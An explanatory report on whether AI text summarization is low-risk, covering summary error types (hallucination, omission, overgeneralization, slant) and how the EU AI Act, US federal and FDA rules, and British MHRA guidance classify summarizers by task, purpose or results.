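# Is AI summarization low-risk, and do risk tiers based on task predict harm?

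## What a summary can get wrong, and what a risk tier is

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Engineers have worked on it since the 1950s. Current systems are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. People use them to condense news stories, research papers, patient records and case files. Regulators and organisations that sort AI systems by risk often place summarization near the bottom of the scale, well below systems that score, rank or recommend. Whether it belongs there depends on what summaries get wrong and what the scale measures.

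### Copying sentences and writing new ones

Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, distinguish two main kinds of summary. Extractive summaries copy sentences from the source, while abstractive summaries put its content into new words. Most extractive systems label each sentence 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it. The survey includes both kinds of summary for a news article about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda. The extractive version consists of three sentences from the article, none of which contains his first name. The abstractive version opens with his full name and combines the height of the observation wheel he will walk on, from the article's first sentence, with the date of the stunt, from its second.

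A language model writes the abstractive kind. It takes in the source together with an instruction, such as a request for three sentences in plain English. It then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, until it produces a marker for the end. With D for the source and s₁ to sₙ for the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is

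p(s₁, …, sₙ | D) = p(s₁ | D) × p(s₂ | s₁, D) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, D)

The source appears in every factor, so it influences every word, but this basic procedure has no step that copies sentences from the source or compares the finished text with it. Developers can add such a comparison as a separate stage.

A summary can depart from its source for several reasons. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that training typically rewarded a model for matching a reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward it for sticking to the document. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two more causes. The model's output may reflect information it absorbed in training instead of the document in the prompt. And because each token depends on the ones before it,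 an early error carries over into the rest.

Older systems needed special training to summarize. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) explains that current models summarize on request, as one of many language tasks. There may therefore be no separate summarization product to classify, because the same model would rank the documents or recommend what to do about them if the user typed a different instruction.

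Copying sentences from the source is safer than rewriting them, but the resulting summary can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked annotators to examine 1,600 extractive summaries from 16 systems, and they found at least one misleading feature in 30% of them. One source article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave their rubbish behind, and that this is why an Indian army team planned a clean-up. One system dropped the part about rubbish, so "that's why" in its summary linked the clean-up to the climbers' failure to reach the summit, even though every sentence was copied from the article.

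### Four kinds of error

An invented news item of five sentences is enough to show the main ways in which a summary fails:

> A clinic gave a new sleeping tablet to 60 adults under 50. After four weeks, 36 of them slept at least half an hour longer each night. Nine reported dizziness in the morning, and two of the nine fell. People who take blood-pressure medicine should not use the tablet. The clinic plans a larger trial next year.

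**Hallucination** is content that contradicts the source or that the source does not support. The sentence "In a trial of a new sleeping tablet, already on sale in pharmacies, 36 of 60 adults slept longer and nobody fell" has both. "Nobody fell" contradicts the item, in which two people fell, and the detail about pharmacies is an addition, because the item doesn't mention them. Researchers call a contradiction "intrinsic" and an addition "extrinsic". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the intrinsic type with a summary in which the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine that it had approved in the source. Maynez and colleagues define "intrinsic" a little more broadly, to include any misuse of the source's own material. For example, one of the systems they tested called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article mentioned both Khan and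 the office but did not confirm that he had held it.

**Omission.** "In a four-week trial of a new sleeping tablet, 36 of 60 adults under 50 slept longer, nine felt dizzy and two fell. A larger trial will follow." The item supports every word of this summary, but the summary leaves out the warning about blood-pressure medicine. All summaries leave things out, and a gap counts as an omission only if the reader needed the missing information. A summary that is complete for one reader may therefore be dangerously incomplete for another.

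**Overgeneralization** makes a finding broader than it was in the original text, as in "The new sleeping tablet helps adults sleep longer, though it can cause dizziness, and people on blood-pressure medicine should avoid it." Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, look for three signs of this. A number or quantity disappears, so "36 of 60" people under 50 become "adults". The past tense becomes the present, so what happened in one trial becomes what the tablet does. Or a description becomes advice, as it would if the summary recommended the tablet to anyone who sleeps badly. They judge the summary against the original text. A broader claim may well be true, but it goes beyond the summary the reader asked for.

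**Slant** is a choice of content, order or wording that leaves a different overall impression from the one the source gives. A slanted summary of a trial might read: "Nine people who took a new sleeping tablet reported dizziness, and two of them fell. People on blood-pressure medicine should not use it." Again each statement is correct, but a reader would think the trial went badly, when most of the participants slept longer. Zhang, Wan and Bansal have a separate category for summaries that mislead through biased selection or a sharp change of sentiment.

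These faults overlap. Strictly speaking, the source doesn't support an overgeneralized sentence any more than it supports a hallucination, and dropping a qualifier is a small omission. A reader who compares each sentence of a summary with the source will find the hallucinations and, with some care, the overgeneralizations. But this comparison can miss omission and slant, because each sentence can be accurate on its own. To find them, the reader has to start from the source and check what the summary left out.

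### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

All four faults are departures from the source. Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the summary, from factuality, which is whether a statement is true, whatever the source contains.

A summary can be factual without being faithful to its source, and the reverse is also possible. Maynez and colleagues describe an article about the selection of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, so that detail was factual but unfaithful. If the clinic had miscounted and only 26 people slept longer, a summary that repeated the figure 36 would be faithful but wrong.

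Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept summaries that add true information missing from the source if it makes the summary better, but noted that researchers disagreed about this. Whether such an addition is acceptable depends largely on how the summary will be used. Adding a correct year helps in a news digest but is a problem in the summary of a court file, because the reader will believe that the file contains it.

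The word "hallucination" often covers both failures. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) use it for content that is factually incorrect, contradictory or made up without a reliable basis, and Yang and colleagues divide it into a factuality type and a faithfulness type. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore measure how often a model answers general questions wrongly without a document to work from. A rate measured this way is weak evidence of how well the model will summarize a document.

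### Risk tiers and what they can rest on

A risk tier is a class of AI uses that carries a fixed set of duties. A law or company policy defines the tiers, and anyone who wants to use a system looks up the duties for the tier that covers their use. A tier may require nothing, a notice to users, or a long programme of testing, documentation and supervision.

The main argument for tiers is that they keep legal duties in proportion to the danger. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system so broadly that the definition includes many harmless programs, and Gil Gasiola (2025) explains in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that heavy duties for all of them would be disproportionate. Recital 26 of the Act therefore calls for rules that fit the "intensity and scope of the risks". In *Risk levels*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with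 its severity.

The European Commission presents the Act as a scheme of four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring people for credit or helping to prepare court rulings. From 2 December 2027, these uses will carry strict duties, including risk assessment, activity logs, detailed documentation and human oversight. AI inside regulated products such as lifts has until 2 August 2028. The third level carries transparency duties; for instance, people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act sets no rules for the last level, where the Commission places spam filters and most other AI now in use. Gil Gasiola objects that this scheme is too neat, because the Act explicitly defines only the high-risk level and the transparency duties apply alongside the others, so a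 single system can be high-risk and also carry transparency duties.

A tier has to rest on some fact about the system, and there are three candidates: the task, the purpose and the measured results.

Task-based tiering assigns a risk tier according to the kind of operation a system performs, such as summarizing, translating, ranking or deciding, so all summarizers share a tier. The method is cheap and quick, it works before anyone has used the system, and two officials who apply it will usually agree. An organisation with several hundred AI tools to sort may have no other practical way to begin.

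Tiering by purpose assigns a risk tier according to what the operation is for. A tool that summarizes staff meeting minutes and one that summarizes asylum files may run on the same model with the same instruction, but a purpose-based rule can still put them in different tiers. Applying such a rule takes more information than tiering by task alone, and some of it comes from the provider, who states what the system is meant for.

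The most direct way to assign a risk tier is to measure how often the summaries contain errors, how many of those errors readers catch, and what happens as a result of the ones they miss. This is also the most expensive way, and the results go out of date when the model changes. The most important figures can be collected only after people have begun to rely on the tool.

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. The Council of the EU, in *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as a law about the risks of "specific uses of AI". Task also matters, because Article 6(3) can exempt a system from the high-risk class if it does only certain limited jobs. The general-purpose models behind many summarizers fall under separate rules that depend on a model's capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

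### Why summarization looks safe

The Bundesnetzagentur lists systems that generate text, chatbots and recommendation algorithms under limited risk, and adds that most of them pose only a low risk. Summarization is a kind of text generation, and there are good reasons to think it is one of the less risky kinds.

First, a summary always has a source that can be used to settle disputes about what it should contain, whereas there may be no such document for an open question put to a chatbot. Second, a person can therefore check the summary, and many organisations rely on someone reviewing the output before it has any effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Third, the tool decides nothing. The person who receives its text grants the visa or prescribes the drug, and answers for that decision. Recital 53 of the Act uses similar reasoning to treat the possible impact of work that only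 prepares for an assessment as very low. Its examples include text and speech processing and the translation of initial documents.

Each of these reasons depends on something that the word "summarize" leaves open. The reader must have access to the source and must actually check the summary against it, although the purpose of a summary is to spare people that reading. Someone who decides from the summary alone can use only the information it contains. In the version of the sleeping-tablet item that omits the warning, the omission probably doesn't matter to a commuter glancing at the news, but a doctor with a patient on blood-pressure medicine may prescribe the tablet. The task, the text and the error are the same in both cases, and the machine makes no decision in either.

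The harm from AI summarization depends on how many summaries people use, how often the summaries are wrong, how often readers miss the errors, and how much the missed errors matter. The task predicts harm well enough to be a sound basis for a risk tier if these quantities stay within a narrow range across newsrooms, asylum offices and hospitals, or if even the worst use of summarization does less damage than a typical system in the high-risk class. It is a poor basis if summarizers differ more from one another than they do from systems in higher tiers.

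## How the EU AI Act classifies a summarization system

The AI Act has no entry for summarization. A summarizer's risk class depends on the use its provider intends, whether Annex III lists that use, and, if so, whether Article 6(3) exempts the system because it performs only a limited task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed guide to these steps and includes dozens of worked examples, several about summaries.

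The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. National authorities will probably still start from them. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance tools, advises companies that depart from the Commission's reading to keep a written record of their reasons. The Commission took comments until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published that version by early December, so the examples below could still change.

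### Intended purpose

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider sets the system's intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Any use outside that purpose counts as misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it. A summarization system is therefore classified before anyone reads its summaries, based on what the provider has written about it.

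Many summarizers are general assistants that will condense whatever the user pastes in. If the instructions and advertising present a system as suitable for a wide range of uses and do not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission counts the high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's own examples encourage them. Taken literally, this means an assistant advertised as able to summarize any document could be high-risk until its provider clearly rules out uses such as assessing asylum claims or job applicants.

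A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing the system's purpose. An immigration office would do this if it bought a tool for summarizing meetings and set it up to assess the credibility of asylum seekers.

### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement, asylum and justice. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose includes a use listed for that area. The listed uses include assisting authorities in examining asylum applications and assisting a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, and a summarizer can do either.

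Whether a summarization tool is on the list can depend on who uses it. A tool that summarizes case files may be on the list when a judge uses it, but it is not when a party's lawyer does, because the lawyer does not act on the court's behalf. An expert appointed by the court might be acting on its behalf.

The list includes five law enforcement uses: assessing who may become a victim of crime, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of offending, and profiling during an investigation. Summarizing a police file is not one of them, so a police summarizer seems to fall outside the list unless its purpose includes one of the five, for instance if it is meant to point out which witness statements look unreliable.

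Medical tools can also be high-risk under Article 6(1). This rule applies to an AI system if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and needs a third-party assessment. The Article 6(3) filter does not apply to these systems.

Human review makes no difference at this stage, although it is one of the usual reasons for treating summarization as safe. In paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, the European Commission explains that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. The reviewer's role can later help show that the system does only procedural or preparatory work, but a provider cannot reach the low tier simply by requiring someone to check the output. In its discussion of lie detectors at borders, the Commission also warns that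 officials may rely too much on a system's output even when they make the final decision themselves.

### The Article 6(3) filter

A provider whose system has a listed use can still take it out of the high-risk class if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a written decision.
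- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Most summarizers would have to rely on the last of these, the exemption for preparatory tasks. The European Commission decides whether a task is preparatory by looking at its role in the decision process and how close it comes to the final decision. Providing general background for the official qualifies, but making a recommendation or evaluating the case does not. For example, the Commission considers that a tool that gives a benefits officer references to legal provisions and internal guidelines could be exempt, partly because it does not analyse the claim. A summary of the claimant's file is harder to defend as preparatory, because the officer has to assess that file.

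Article 6(3) begins by exempting systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Under paragraph 88 of the draft, a system that meets one of the conditions may count as free of significant risk even if some risks remain. There is no separate assessment of how much harm the system could do, so the provider does not have to show that the risk is small.

In the same paragraph, the Commission says the filter should be read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under that reading, an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. An authority could therefore argue that officials rely on a summary too heavily for it to count as preparatory. A high error rate would matter only as far as it helped to show such influence.

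This design has the usual advantages of task-based tiering. Providers can apply it before release, and those with similar tools should reach the same answer. Requiring a full risk assessment for every small tool would bring back much of the work the exemption is meant to remove.

### Profiling and combined systems

A system that profiles people cannot use the filter, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. A tool that summarizes personal files always processes personal data automatically, so it profiles people if it also evaluates them. The European Commission says an evaluation must include some prediction, assessment or judgement. "She worked as a nurse from 2015 to 2019" reports a fact from a file, whereas "she has an unstable work history"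 is a judgement about the person. A tool with a listed use is probably high-risk if its purpose includes writing such judgements.

The Commission also assesses combined systems as a whole, so that providers cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into harmless parts. One of its examples is a court system for repetitive cases that extracts the relevant facts from each claim, groups similar claims, searches earlier decisions for similar cases, and suggests text for the judgment. A separate product that only extracted facts and grouped claims could be exempt as a preparatory task, but the combined system is high-risk as a whole, including those steps.

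The same rule covers agentic systems, in which AI components carry out a series of linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. It also covers a single assistant for asylum officers that summarizes the interview and helps analyse whether the applicant is eligible. The summarizer can be assessed on its own only if the provider makes it truly separable and puts it into service independently. This matters for current products because many assistants that summarize a document also answer questions about it and propose what to do next.

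### Who checks the classification

The provider decides whether its own system passes the filter. It must document the assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the file should contain:

- the intended purpose of the system
- the reason why it would otherwise be high-risk
- the condition or conditions it meets, and why
- the reason why it does not perform profiling

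Nothing on this list requires a test result. A provider can complete the file without knowing how often its summaries contain hallucinations or omissions.

National authorities can ask for the file at any time, examine the system and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, reduced the information that providers of exempt systems must register. It kept the registration requirement on the ground that registration is crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

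If a system passes the filter, its provider and deployer are exempt from all of the Act's high-risk duties, including the requirement that the system be accurate. The Act therefore requires evidence of accuracy only for summarizers in the high-risk class, and leaves exempt ones untested unless an authority steps in. Other laws still apply, including the EU's data protection rules.

### The summarization examples side by side

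The draft contains enough examples of summaries and similar digests to compare them directly.

| What the system produces | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases and plain-language summaries of judgments | Outside Annex III | Administrative work that does not affect the case |
| Timelines of events documented in court evidence | Outside Annex III | Organises the material without evaluating it |
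| Summaries of published judgments in a public database | Listed use, but exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Neutral summaries of asylum or visa interviews | Listed use, but exempt | Preparatory task |
| Monthly reports compiled from staff attendance records | Listed use, but exempt | Preparatory task |
| Summaries or selections of key arguments from a court transcript | Possibly high-risk | Goes beyond transcription and may bear on the decision |
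| Summaries that identify the relevant legal aspects of retrieved sources | Likely high-risk | Helps the judge to interpret facts and law |

All of these systems condense text, yet they range from unregulated to probably high-risk, so on paper the EU does not put summarizers in a tier by task alone. Across the rows, the tier depends mainly on how close the summary comes to a decision about a particular person or case. A press summary appears after the judge has ruled. A database of published judgments serves the public as well as the courts, and the system does not start from the facts of a pending case. If the system selected precedents by analysing those facts and suggested how they apply, the European Commission would class it as high-risk.

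Closeness to a decision is a sensible but imperfect proxy for harm. A judge who relies on a database summary that misstates a precedent may decide a case wrongly, yet the exemption does not depend on how often the summaries are wrong. Similarly, the Commission accepts that errors in a court transcript may affect fundamental rights. It still keeps ordinary speech-to-text systems for hearings outside the high-risk class, because classification depends on a system's purpose rather than the damage a mistake could do.

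Small changes in function can also move a system from one row to another. A tool that marks word-for-word differences between an asylum seeker's current and earlier statements is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it labels some of them as credibility concerns. A summary that mentions one discrepancy and leaves out five others has a similar effect without a label, because the officer will assume the one it mentions is important.

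The employment examples do not directly cover CV summaries. Software that displays an applicant's employment history unaltered may fall outside the high-risk list, and a tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database is exempt. Tools that produce "competence profiles" on which shortlisting depends are high-risk. A tool that writes abstractive CV summaries is somewhere between these, since it rewrites the history and leaves parts out. Its class would probably depend on how a recruiter uses it. The Commission interprets "evaluate candidates" broadly, and a system can fall under it by appreciably influencing who gets the job, even if it does not determine the outcome.

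### Neutral summaries of asylum interviews

The asylum exemption is the most important example for judging summarizers, because the text is about one person and the decision can be irreversible. The European Commission exempts systems that transcribe asylum interviews, translate the transcripts or produce neutral summaries for the file, provided they do not suggest an outcome or advise on next steps. The exemption does not cover a system that assesses credibility, links the applicant's statements to the law, or introduces "elements not contained in the applicant's statements". Britain's Home Office has tested a tool that summarizes asylum interviews.

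The last of these exclusions describes an extrinsic hallucination. Suppose an applicant says, "Men came to my brother's shop and asked for me. Two weeks later I left." A summary that reads "The applicant fled after armed men threatened his brother" adds weapons and a threat. It also implies that the visit caused the applicant to leave, when the applicant said only that one came after the other.

The draft leaves open two readings of the exclusion. Under one reading, it depends only on what the provider intends the system to do, so an invented threat is a malfunction and the tool remains exempt however often this happens. This fits the rest of the Act, where classification follows intended purpose, but it means the exemption rests on the assumption that the summaries are faithful.

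The exclusion may instead depend on what the system actually writes. A provider would then have to measure unsupported content before claiming the exemption, but the draft sets no threshold for how much is acceptable. If a single unsupported addition ruled a system out, hardly any abstractive summarizer used on thousands of interviews could qualify.

In other examples, the Commission is strict about omissions. A tool that organises an asylum file is exempt if it does not rank the materials by importance or omit any of them, and a tool that extracts location data from a phone should provide all of it without prioritising any of it. No summary could meet these standards, since every summary leaves things out. "Neutral" must therefore mean something weaker for summaries, but the asylum examples do not define it. A provider could claim that its summaries are neutral because they contain no opinions,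 even if they regularly omit details that support the applicant's account.

### Where a news assistant falls

A news assistant answers questions about current events or condenses articles for the general public. No entry in Annex III covers news as such. The closest is point 8(b), which covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It applies only if people are also directly exposed to the output, as they are when they read a news summary.

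Most news assistants are outside this entry because they are not intended to influence voters. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to general recommender systems, which are not high-risk merely because they show people political content that may affect their opinions. Because a system's actual effect does not matter, an assistant that mistakenly misreported a candidate's policies to millions of voters would not be high-risk, while a little-used app that matched voters with the closest party would be.

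A news service run by a party or affiliated with a campaign may still fall under point 8(b), as may one that offers voting advice. The Commission excludes general-purpose chatbots on the assumption that they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to recommend a candidate or giving only neutral, factual information about the election. The low classification again depends on the output being factual, but there is no measure of how often it is.

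Article 50 of the Act imposes transparency duties on those who provide or use news assistants. The provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning are exempt from marking, but this exemption would not cover an assistant that adds claims of its own. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

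*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission issued guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July. These duties require disclosure of where a text came from, but they do not require a summary to be faithful to its source articles. A publisher whose editors review the summaries may not need to disclose anything.

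The number of readers matters under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate risks and undergo audits. When an assistant is part of such a service, the Commission itself supervises it under the amended AI Act, and those requirements serve as the first check. The European Parliament and Council justified this by the services' reach and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". A summary at the top of a page of search results can therefore come under closer scrutiny than its AI Act class would suggest.

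### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament, and the rest are still in development.

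Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the amendment did not postpone the duty to disclose AI interactions. For summarizers, the main dates are now:

- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act applies, including the transparency duties.
- **2 December 2026:** the marking duty reaches text-generating systems that were already on the market before August.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties apply to Annex III uses such as asylum, employment and justice.
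- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to a summarizer for asylum files or job applications, whether or not it would pass the filter.

A high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's cut-off date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Such systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to the European Commission. Providers of summarizers often replace the underlying language model, so whether an older high-risk summarizer has to comply largely depends on whether authorities regard this as a significant change.

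### One summarizer with two purposes

Suppose a company sells a program that summarizes job interview transcripts in half a page each. One summary in 20 leaves out a qualification the candidate mentioned.

The company first markets the program to job seekers, who record their own interviews and use the summaries to prepare for the next one. Annex III lists systems for recruiting and selecting people, but this use takes place outside the selection process and the employer does not control it. For the same reason, the European Commission excludes tools that help candidates improve their CVs from the list. The program is therefore not high-risk, and the company doesn't need to use the filter or register the program in the database. It may still have to mark the text as AI-generated.

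The company then offers the same program to recruiters, who will read the summaries to choose candidates for a second interview. This purpose is on the list, so the program is high-risk unless the filter exempts it. The program does more than a narrow procedural task, because it selects and rewrites what the candidate said. It does not improve finished work, since the recruiter has not yet decided, and it does not look for patterns in past decisions. The only remaining ground for exemption is that it performs a preparatory task. The company could cite the exemption for neutral summaries of asylum interviews, but an authority could reply that the recruiters' summaries serve as competence profiles for a shortlist, so the result is uncertain. If the program also describes candidates as "confident" or "poorly organised", however, it is profiling them and cannot be exempt.

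A job seeker who reads the summary was at the interview and may well notice the omitted qualification, but a recruiter who reads only the summary will not, and may reject the candidate because of it. The error rate is the same for both groups of customers and does not affect either classification. The Act's accuracy requirement would oblige the company to address the errors only if the recruiters' version were classified as high-risk.

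## How the United States, Britain and Canada classify the same tools

The EU classifies summarizers under one law, whoever uses them. In the United States, Britain and Canada, different bodies set rules for different groups of users, so a summarizer in a benefits office can face a different test from one in a hospital in the same country. This section compares the tests by applying each to a program that condenses a person's file to one page for whoever will make a decision about that person.

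### US federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the memo merged two Biden administration classes, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, into a single class of "high-impact" AI.

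AI is high-impact when it meets two conditions. Its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to housing, credit, employment or government services.

A summarizer for disability benefit claims easily meets the condition about effect, but its weight in the decision is harder to judge. If two caseworkers receive the same one-page summary of a 200-page file, one might use it to find her way around the file as she reads it, while the other decides from the summary alone. The summary is a principal basis for his decisions and probably not for hers, even though the software and its errors are the same. OMB does not define "principal basis", but a footnote to the memo confirms that AI can be part of a decision process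 in a sensitive field without being high-impact. The agency would have to know how its caseworkers use the summaries to classify the summarizer correctly.

OMB, like the European Commission, accepts that a tool can be in the demanding class with or without human oversight.

The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include deciding claims for benefits, screening job applicants and preparing risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek asylum. The list includes translation when the result is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision, but it does not include summarizing. The EU's lawmakers, by contrast, gave the translation of initial documents as an example of low-impact preparatory work. It is also hard to see why translating an interview should be presumed high-impact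 when summarizing it is not, since a summary leaves out most of what a translator would try to keep.

A summarizer can still be presumed high-impact because of the decision it supports, such as one on a benefits claim. If the agency then concludes that the tool is not high-impact, an official must put this in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. OMB does not require written reasons for tools outside the 15 categories.

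Before launching a high-impact AI tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. After launch, it must monitor performance, train staff, and offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact tool that falls short, although small pilots are exempt and the chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. These testing duties do not apply to a summarizer that is not classed as high-impact, so an agency may classify a summarizer before anyone has counted its errors.

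Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but it is an incomplete record of summarizers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies only to certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial software, because OMB considers it impracticable to report each one. High-impact uses still need their own entries. If staff summarize documents with a standard office package, and this is among the uses OMB exempts from individual reporting, the public may find neither a separate entry nor an explanation of why the agency considers it low-impact.

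### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. A presentation by the FDA lists five:

- administrative support of a health care facility
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle
- electronic patient records
- transferring, storing, converting or displaying data
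- clinical decision support, which helps a health professional decide about a patient

None of these headings mentions summarizing, so a developer has to argue that a tool fits one of them based on what the summary is for. A tool that only condenses a patient's record for the doctor makes no recommendation, so its developer would most naturally rely on the headings for patient records or administrative support.

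If the tool also recommends something, it has to qualify as clinical decision support to be exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, sets out the agency's current reading of that exemption. It replaced guidance from 2022. Critics of the earlier guidance, including the present chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions without a basis in the statute.

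The last of the exemption's four criteria matters most here. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient. A common argument for the safety of summaries is that a person can check them, and this criterion makes that a legal condition. However, the criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors seldom check anything.

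Summaries also make it harder to review the basis for a recommendation. If a tool recommends a drug and displays the five facts it relied on, the doctor can judge whether those facts support the drug, but she has to open the record to find out that it contains a sixth, such as an allergy.

One of the FDA's new examples is software that analyses a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary of them for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* concludes that the guidance permits this kind of summarizing, and points out that the FDA's test concerns what a tool is used for, not how it works.

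### AI scribes in Britain's health service

British regulators have reversed their position on almost exactly this question for AI scribes, also called ambient voice technology, which record a consultation and write it up.

In April 2025, NHS England, which leads the health service in England, distinguished transcribing from summarizing. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported that scribes producing only transcripts were "likely not medical devices", whereas those using generative AI to summarize "likely would qualify". By June, according to SSLMCs, which represents local medical committees, NHS England had told practices that any scribe that summarized consultations must have at least Class I status, the lowest class of medical device. This approach also tiered products by task, but it put those that summarized in the higher tier.

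A November 2025 search described in the preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 AI scribes on sale to British clinicians. Companies explicitly claimed Class I device status for only nine of them, although some of the others may have offered transcripts alone.

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which decides what counts as a medical device, changed the line for scribes. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to summarize a consultation for the clinician to review and edit. Nor is a tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's existing record, a task very close to summarizing a person's file. The MHRA accepts that such documents can be valuable for clinical decisions, but does not think this alone gives the software a medical purpose.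 It published the guidance in close partnership with NHS England, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, so NHS England now supports a different line from the one it drew earlier.

Classification depends on the purpose that the manufacturer states in the instructions, labelling and advertising. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions. One is sold without medical claims and is not a device. The other is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The rule is reasonable in that doctors are more likely to base treatment on a product's summaries if the company encourages them to. But a doctor who opens last month's summary before an appointment will probably rely on it whatever the manufacturer advertised, and both products would omit the same facts.

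A disclaimer does not change a product's medical purpose. In another of the MHRA's examples, the maker describes its scribe as administrative, but the user can ask for "generated insights" that include possible diagnoses and treatments. That product is a medical device despite its on-screen warning. So is a tool that drafts a report from a clinician's dictation and test results and adds suggested diagnoses. In its radiology example, the FDA is willing to let a drafted summary contain a diagnostic recommendation, at least where the radiologist can review the basis for it.

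Devices that provide "decisive information" for a diagnosis belong in Class IIa, and an outside body must certify them. The MHRA gives the example of software that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, where clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate to choose treatment.

The MHRA's position on hallucination is clearer than the one in the European Commission's draft on asylum interviews. The MHRA treats a symptom invented by a scribe as an unintended output, which does not in itself give the product a new purpose, so a scribe can make such errors and stay outside the device rules. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before they resort to warnings.

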